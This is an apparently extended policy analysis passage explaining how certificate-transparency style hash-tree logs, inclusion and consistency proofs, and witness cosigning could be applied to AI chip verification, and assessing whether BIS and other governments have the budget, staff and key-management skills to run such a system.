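1. **Submission.** Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to a log. The log's server checks that the draft comes from a recognised authority.
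2. **Signed promise.** The server returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. Many browsers reject certificates that don't have timestamps from at least two logs.
3. **Hash tree.** The server hashes each certificate, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one hash, the top hash, is left. The server signs the top hash, and this signed summary is called a tree head.
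4. **Inclusion proof.** Anyone can ask for proof that a particular certificate is in the tree.
5. **Consistency proof.** Anyone can also ask for proof that the current tree contains everything in an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.
6. **Monitoring.** Website owners, or companies working for them, read the new entries and look for certificates that the owners did not request.

Suppose a log holds eight certificates. To prove that it includes the third, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of the fourth certificate, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. An outsider hashes the third certificate, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the signed top hash. If the certificate were missing or different, the two would not match.

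Each extra hash doubles the size of the tree that a proof can cover, so a proof for *n* entries needs at most

⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A million entries need 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Each hash is 32 bytes long, so the whole proof takes up 640 bytes. A log with an entry for each of the world's 20 million or so advanced AI chips would need only 25 hashes.

Consistency proofs are about as short. If someone remembers the top hash from when the log had four entries, the operator can prove that an eight-entry tree extends it by supplying the combined hash of the four new entries. If the operator had changed an old entry, combining the remembered hash with the supplied one would not produce the new top hash. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the formula above gives, or 21 for a million entries.

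If this system had been in place in 2011, Chrome would have rejected the false Google certificate unless the intruder had logged it. In that case, Google could have found it by about 11 July, more than three weeks before the interception surged on 4 August.

### Showing different histories to different people

A log's operator can still cheat by keeping two versions of the tree, which researchers call a split view. *CertLedger* (2018) explains how an attacker who controlled a log could add a false certificate to a second tree and show that tree only to the victims, whose browsers would receive a valid inclusion proof. Monitors would see the other tree, which contains nothing suspicious and passes every consistency check.

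Two people can expose the trick by comparing the signed tree heads they received. If the tree heads cover the same number of entries but have different top hashes, they prove that the operator cheated, because only the operator's key could have signed both. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) describes how browsers and websites could exchange tree heads automatically. Even if a government intercepted a whole country's traffic, one browser connecting to a website outside the interception could reveal the conflict. But reporting a suspicious certificate can reveal which site a user was visiting.

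Outside witnesses can prevent a split view instead of discovering it later. A witness signs a new tree head only if it extends the last one the witness signed, and browsers reject tree heads without enough of these signatures. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) found that this could protect users even if an attacker had stolen the keys of an authority and several logs and could block the user's browser from contacting honest logs.

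Suppose that a tree head needs signatures from *k* of *n* witnesses. Two conflicting tree heads need 2*k* signatures in total, so at least

2*k* − *n* witnesses

must sign both. If 3 of 5 signatures are enough, one dishonest witness can make a split view possible. If 4 are needed, it takes three dishonest witnesses, but any two can stop the log by refusing to sign. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency systems, also warns that a log with too few witnesses could stall.

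### The logs today

The logs have had trouble keeping up with the web's growth. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) writes that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its original logs cost nearly $1 million a year to run. Several important logs had also failed to add certificates by the promised deadline.

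Let's Encrypt has since closed those logs and moved to a simpler design that stores the tree as ordinary files and adds each certificate before returning the signed timestamp. According to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, the first log of this kind costs about $10,000 a year, so smaller organisations can afford to run one.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) proposes going further with a new kind of certificate that consists mainly of a proof of inclusion in a public tree, so an authority could not issue one without logging it. Google plans to invite organisations whose logs Chrome already accepts, in early 2027, to help introduce these certificates publicly, and to admit more authorities later that year. Google also suggests that continuous public monitoring could replace authorities' annual audits.

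The logs have exposed mistakes. In 2015 Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested, which Symantec had created during testing. But a log is useful only if someone reads it, and even experts can fail to. Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the American company Cloudflare. The certificates sat in public logs for up to 18 months. Cloudflare runs logs and sells monitoring to its customers, but it admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that its monitoring system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to internet addresses. The system also produced so many routine alerts that staff had not switched it on for all the company's sites.

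Outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025. Cloudflare mishandled two private reports before a third report, posted to a public mailing list, reached the right team. Microsoft blocked the certificates within about nine hours of hearing from Cloudflare. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. The discovery was partly luck, because most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left them out of the public logs.

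In a more serious case, discovered in 2023, someone obtained Let's Encrypt certificates for jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, and intercepted its traffic at the companies that hosted its servers in Germany, perhaps for six months. The service's operators found out only because the interceptor let a certificate expire, according to *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs*. Let's Encrypt routinely logs its certificates, so monitoring the logs would probably have caught this much sooner. Another messaging service later said it would start doing so (Unredacted's *What we're doing in response to the jabber.ru MITM attack* (2023)).

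### What a chip log could record

A chip log could use the same hash tree, with entries from the chipmaker, the verifier and whoever issues operating licences.

| Entry | Abuse it could expose | Who would be likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signatures | A secret version made for one country's chips | The chipmaker, if a thief had its key; otherwise anyone tracking its releases |
| Reference values | A value added for a week to pass doctored firmware, then deleted | Anyone reading the log |
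| Operating licences | Extra licences for a favoured company | An auditor with access to the details |
| Revocations | Withdrawal of trust from a lawful owner's chips | The owner |
| Verdicts | A failure quietly changed to a pass | An auditor with the original evidence |

Logging firmware signatures could be especially useful to importing countries. If chips accepted only firmware with an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures, the US government could not secretly order Nvidia to send a special update to German chips. German officials would see that the version existed and could ask what it was for. Urgent fixes would not have to wait for German experts to read the code, as they would if Germany had to sign each update. But the log would contain only the firmware's hash, so Germany would still need access to the code to find out what it did.

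Rival states could act as witnesses. A witness needs to see only the tree heads and consistency proofs, so China could help guard an American log without learning what was in it. If both countries had to sign every tree head, nobody could show either one a different history without help from that country's own witness. Either country could also stop the log by refusing to sign, so chips would need a way to accept security fixes during a dispute.

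False passes would be harder to catch than false certificates. Google complains if it finds an unauthorised certificate for google.com, and the owner of a wrongly failed chip would complain too. But a smuggler whose chip wrongly passed would stay quiet, so someone else would have to check a random sample of passes against the raw evidence, as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

A verifier could also leave a failure out of the log. To prevent this, it could log each check under a number before sending the chip a challenge and add the result afterwards. A number without a result would show that something was missing. This would work only if somebody else decided which chips to check and when. Otherwise, the verifier could run tests privately and log only the ones it liked.

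The volume of data would be manageable. One verdict per day for each of 20 million chips comes to about 7.3 billion verdicts a year. At 1 kilobyte each, that is 7.3 terabytes, about the size of one of Let's Encrypt's old logs covering six months of certificates.

### Hiding the fleet while publishing the log

A public list of verdicts would show rivals and thieves how many chips each company had and where, so owners would rightly refuse to publish chip locations this way. The web has a milder version of this problem. *SoK* notes that attackers can read certificate logs to find new services that might have weak security.

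The log could instead hold commitments, which fix a record's contents without revealing them. The verifier hashes the record together with a long random number and publishes only the hash. Later, it can give an investigator the record and the random number. The investigator hashes them again and compares the result with the log to see whether anyone has changed the record since.

The random number is essential because chip records are easy to guess. With 20 million chips, 1,000 possible sites and two possible verdicts, there are only 40 billion possible records. A modern GPU could hash them all in under a minute and see which hashes matched the log. A random number of 256 bits would make this guessing infeasible.

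Commitments hide the contents of the log but not the number of entries, which could reveal the size of a fleet. The verifier could combine a company's records for each day into a private hash tree and publish only its top hash. Everyone would see one 32-byte entry a day, whether the company had 1,000 chips or 100,000. The length of an inclusion proof from the private tree could still hint at the number of records, since a 17-hash proof suggests between about 65,000 and 131,000. Padding every company's tree to the same size with dummy records would prevent this.

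Secrecy makes monitoring harder, because outsiders can't recognise a bad entry if they can't read it. It would be sensible to publish firmware signatures and reference values in full, since they reveal nothing about any particular fleet, and to publish only commitments for licences, verdicts and locations. Revocations are harder to classify, because verifiers need to know which keys to reject, but a public notice that 5,000 of one company's chips had lost their certificates would reveal a lot about that company. Auditors would need the legal right to choose and open a random sample of the hidden entries.

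### What a log cannot fix

A log reveals abuse only after it has happened. If a company wrongly loses its operating licences, a perfect log will help it in court but won't keep its chips running in the meantime. A smuggler who obtains a false pass may have moved the chips before anyone samples that entry.

A log also cannot show that a chip's report is accurate. If Nvidia's firmware reported the wrong measurements, the log would preserve the false report, and everyone would see the same copy. Code in the chip, probably written by Nvidia, would also have to enforce the rule that chips accept only logged firmware. Detecting false reports would still require checks from outside the chip.

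The hardest problem is what to do after a log shows that the chipmaker was dishonest or careless. Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar because its customers could get certificates from other companies. If a regulator stopped trusting Nvidia's root key, it would reject every H100 at once, and another company could vouch for those chips only after enrolling each one.

Entrust's removal offers a milder option. Chrome used the signed timestamps from the logs to tell old certificates from new ones, so Entrust could not evade the deadline by backdating certificates. If a chip log recorded when Nvidia certified each chip, BIS could refuse chips certified after a certain date and leave those already installed alone. Buyers would still have few other places to get new chips, and BIS would still rely on evidence from the old ones.

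Verifiers, auditors and landmark operators are much easier to replace, if others are ready to take over. When DigiNotar collapsed, dozens of other authorities were already issuing certificates that browsers trusted. BIS would need to accredit at least two verifiers from the start and test that each could take over checking the other's chips. Otherwise, it might discover that a verifier was dishonest and have to keep using it for months.

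## Do governments have the skills and staff to run the system?

If a chipmaker or auditor turned out to be dishonest, a government might have to take over its work and would need staff who could guard cryptographic keys, run servers and investigate alerts. BIS, the US export-control bureau, has trouble keeping track of a few hundred inspections, but other public bodies run key systems that cover millions of devices. Whether a government could do the work therefore depends largely on which agency gets the job.

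### Five different jobs

The staffing figures in this table are rough, because nobody has run such a system for AI chips.

| Job | What it takes | Who does something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding signing keys | Secure hardware at two or more sites, and perhaps a dozen trained people | Agencies that issue passports or military encryption keys |
| Running landmark servers | Hundreds of servers in many countries, with accurate clocks | The nuclear test-ban monitors in Vienna |
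| Keeping a chip register | A secure database that companies update after each sale or move | National registers of stolen phones |
| Responding at any hour | About five people for each desk | National cyber security centres |
| Following up alerts | Analysts, investigators and inspectors abroad | BIS's own enforcement unit |

Guarding keys takes fewer people than any other part of the work, but they need the rarest skills. They usually use a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that signs messages without releasing its private key. Operators keep the modules for their most important keys disconnected from any network and use them only at key ceremonies. These are scripted, recorded events where several people must each unlock part of the system. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, normally holds four a year for the key that protects the top of the web's address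 system, and at least three of seven volunteers must attend. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed one ceremony by several days.

A government needs about five people to keep one desk ready to respond at any hour. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. The Congressional Budget Office expected the Chip Security Act to require only ten extra staff, which would cover two desks and leave no one for other work.

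Following up on alerts would probably take the most people. Suppose BIS tracked a million chips, and each day one in 10,000 failed to reply for an innocent reason. That would produce 100 alerts a day. If automatic retests cleared 95 of them, about 1,800 a year would still need a person to follow up. A single phone call could clear many at once if a whole site had lost power. But in fiscal 2024, BIS approved only 174 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong.

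### BIS's budget and staff

BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the Trump administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027. Torres (2026), a trade lawyer, notes that the request would fund 1,077 positions. Most of the increase would go to enforcement. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, the bureau head's testimony to Congress, described enforcement resources as "spread too thin" and set out these changes:

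| Enforcement unit | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

Congress has not approved the money. The House Appropriations Committee included the full $450 million in its bill, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* provides $414.2 million. Federal funding runs out on 11 December. Congress will most likely pass another temporary measure at existing levels, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), and one senator expected it to last until February or March. By then, about half of the fiscal year will have passed.

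Even with the money, BIS would have to hire very quickly. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, shows that the enforcement unit added 76 positions in eleven years, growing from 171 in 2013 to 247 in 2024. The request would add 370 positions in one year. About 9% of the bureau's positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, and it had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016.

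Enforcement agents at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) are already busy, with an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Kessler also asked for 38 positions for engineers and other technical experts, who would mainly support enforcement and licensing decisions. BIS would need some of these experts, or people like them, to examine firmware.

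Avellar and Grunewald conclude that $450 million would not fully close the gap, and that the most practical checks for now rely on companies working with BIS.

### Missed inspections and old computers

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024. Of these, 99 were still open in the bureau's case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. In 13 other cases, staff had not added companies with unsatisfactory results to a watch list.

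The 23 missed checks covered only $1.75 million of goods, so they may have done little harm. It is more worrying that managers learned about them from the auditors. The case system cannot flag overdue checks, so supervisors have to look through the files one by one.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), an earlier audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, found similar problems with records. Supporting documents were missing from the case system for 111 of 157 checks. Staff found documents elsewhere for 79 of these, but for seven they couldn't find even the inspector's trip report. They added one company to the watch list 706 days after closing its check. Staff chose which shipments to inspect by comparing spreadsheets by hand, which a senior official likened to "finding a needle in a haystack".

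Signed chip evidence would help with some of this, because a computer can check a signature and detect a missing reply without anyone filing a report. But it would also produce many more cases for BIS, which doesn't always finish the ones it has. BIS's licensing and investigation systems date from 2006 and 2008, according to *Bolstering National Security Via an Empowered Export Control Agency* (Robusto 2024). BIS plans to replace them, and the replacement would have to work before a chip register could. The register would also need better links between systems. GAO found that licensing information sits in several classified and unclassified systems, which other agencies cannot easily search.

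Robusto quotes BIS as admitting that these systems also had "significant cybersecurity vulnerabilities". In 2025 government auditors simulated an attack on the bureau's network for the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's report *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025). MeriTalk, a technology news site, quotes the auditors' finding that BIS "could not detect our attacks until we intentionally acted to trigger alerts". The bureau then failed to contain the attack.

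The harm from an attack on BIS would depend on what it held. An attacker who copied its register would learn where the chips were, but one who stole an operating-licence key could keep any chip running. BIS could therefore start checking locations well before it was ready to issue licences.

### What location checking would cost

The lowest published cost figure is an early one from 2024, when IAPS estimated that a narrow, software-only location-checking scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. IAPS thought the technique was ready to show that chips were outside banned countries, which is easier than finding their exact location.

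The later IAPS figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year assumes 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Georgetown's CSET was more cautious in September 2026, describing the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warning that people had paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings.

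Servers are only part of the cost. BIS's enforcement unit costs about $408,000 per position, so 50 people to keep the register, staff the desks and follow up alerts would cost about $20 million a year. Adding $12.5 million for servers and $2.5 million for inspections of a million chips, at the IAPS rate for private auditors, gives

$20.4 million + $12.5 million + $2.5 million = $35.4 million.

That is about 15% of BIS's current budget, but only 0.07% of the price of a million chips at $50,000 each. The United States can afford it, but hiring the 50 people would be harder.

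### Britain, the European Union and Malaysia

Britain's AI Security Institute has been better at hiring. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it advertised salaries of up to about £145,000. But its staff mainly test AI models. The institute has no legal power to demand evidence from a data centre and does not run a large key system. Britain's experience with keys is in the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, which produces encryption keys for the government and armed forces. A foreign company might accept verification by the institute more readily than verification by an intelligence agency.

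The EU's AI Office has legal powers but fewer technical staff, with 36 people in its evaluation unit. It also needs lawyers and policy officials to enforce the rest of the AI Act. It could ask for help from another part of the European Commission, the Joint Research Centre, which has run a large cryptographic key system for about twenty years.

Malaysia also has some relevant experience. In 1998 it became the first country to issue passports with chips, using a local supplier, and it later put chips in its national identity cards, so its officials know how to issue keys to millions of people. Examining a GPU's firmware takes different skills, and Malaysia has no large AI chip designer to recruit from. It could run landmark servers and a register fairly soon, but it would have to trust Nvidia's reference values.

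### Europe's keys for lorries

The Joint Research Centre's key system is for digital tachographs, which record how long lorry and coach drivers spend at the wheel. Like an AI chip, a tachograph is held by someone who may profit from a false record, since a driver who skips rest breaks can make more deliveries. The EU has required digital tachographs in new lorries since May 2006.

The Joint Research Centre keeps the root key at Ispra, Italy, and uses it to certify a key for each country. The national authorities, some of which hire contractors, then certify the keys in tachographs and drivers' smart cards. The tachographs and cards sign the driving records, so police in Spain can check a Polish lorry without contacting Poland. The system covers millions of vehicles and drivers, but the Ispra staff deal with only a few dozen countries, so they can keep the root key offline and use it rarely.

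Countries outside the EU take part in the tachograph system through a United Nations agreement. Russia joined for international journeys but requires tachographs with Russian cryptography for domestic ones. Rival states might similarly accept a shared root for AI chips they had declared to each other and keep their own roots for military chips.

No theft of the tachograph root key has become public. Drivers cheated in other ways, such as using someone else's card or holding a magnet near the sensor that measures the wheels' movement. The tachograph then signed a false record with a genuine key. From October 2012 the EU required new tachographs to compare the sensor's readings with a second source of motion data.

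The tachograph system has also been slow to change. The first generation used 1,024-bit RSA keys, which the US standards institute told federal agencies to stop using for signatures after 2013. The EU required a new generation with stronger cryptography only from June 2019, and only in new vehicles. In 2023 it required tachographs that could authenticate signals from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, but Galileo's authentication service wasn't ready, so the Commission allowed a transitional version. Nvidia releases a new generation of AI chips every year or two, so a public operator would have much less time to make such changes.

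### Stolen keys

Companies have had important keys stolen. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and later published two of its code-signing certificates along with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and other criminals used them to disguise malware as Nvidia software. The keys were for signing Windows programs, not GPU firmware, so thieves could not have used them to produce a false attestation. The hackers also demanded that Nvidia remove a limit that slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming GPUs. Limits on AI chips would give thieves a similar reason to steal firmware keys.

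A more damaging theft came to light in June 2023. Hackers based in China had obtained a Microsoft key for signing the digital tokens that let people into their email. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, and it could not establish how the hackers had got it. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the hackers use it to enter government ones. They read email at 22 organisations, including that of Gina Raimondo, who oversaw BIS as Commerce Secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs. A US government review board called the intrusion preventable.

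Governments have lost keys too. In 2011 the Finnish security company F-Secure found malware signed with a key belonging to a Malaysian government agricultural institute, whose certificate had expired weeks earlier. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a more serious loss, of hacking tools rather than keys, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. Criminals and foreign states reused the stolen tools, most famously in the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals.

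These cases don't show that either companies or governments are better at guarding secrets, especially as many thefts never become public. How the holder uses a key probably matters more. The tachograph root key can stay in a safe because it signs so rarely, but an issuer of operating licences would have to sign all day, as an email service does with its tokens. If 20 million chips each needed a new licence every 30 days, the issuer would sign about 670,000 licences a day, or nearly eight a second, which is far too many for key ceremonies. The issuer could keep its root key offline and use it to certify online keys that lasted only a week or so, which would limit the damage if an online key were stolen.

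### Borrowing the missing skills

Governments can hire contractors to run servers and guard keys, but they need enough expertise to check the work. Estonia found this out with its national identity cards. In 2017 foreign researchers discovered a flaw in the cards' chips that made it possible to work out private keys, and the government had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 cards. Estonia later accused the manufacturer, Gemalto, of breaching its contract by creating some keys outside the cards, where they could have been copied. The company paid €2.2 million in 2021 to settle the dispute. Estonia recovered fairly well because it could update most cards remotely and had its own experts.

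BIS already depends on outsiders for some of its evidence. According to *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), BIS learned of Huawei's access to millions of TSMC-made chip components only after a private company took apart a Huawei product and told TSMC, which told BIS. Banks wants BIS to buy such analyses directly. This would be quick and useful, but BIS would need to avoid relying on a company that also worked for chipmakers.

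Governments can borrow experts from companies, but those experts may remain loyal to their employers. Nvidia is a partner in the US Tech Force, which recruits technologists into government for about two years. An Nvidia engineer on loan to BIS would understand the firmware better than almost anyone, but should not judge an Nvidia customer. NSA staff would not have that conflict, but foreign buyers might distrust them because the agency helped design the Clipper chip, which had a built-in government backdoor.

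Shared custody of licence keys would reduce the harm from a break-in at BIS. But each organisation would need its own secure hardware and trained staff, and weaker ones might approve whatever the strongest sent them.

None of these arrangements would provide enough investigators who have legal powers. If Congress provides only part of the requested increase, BIS would do better to hire investigators first and leave the servers to a contractor.
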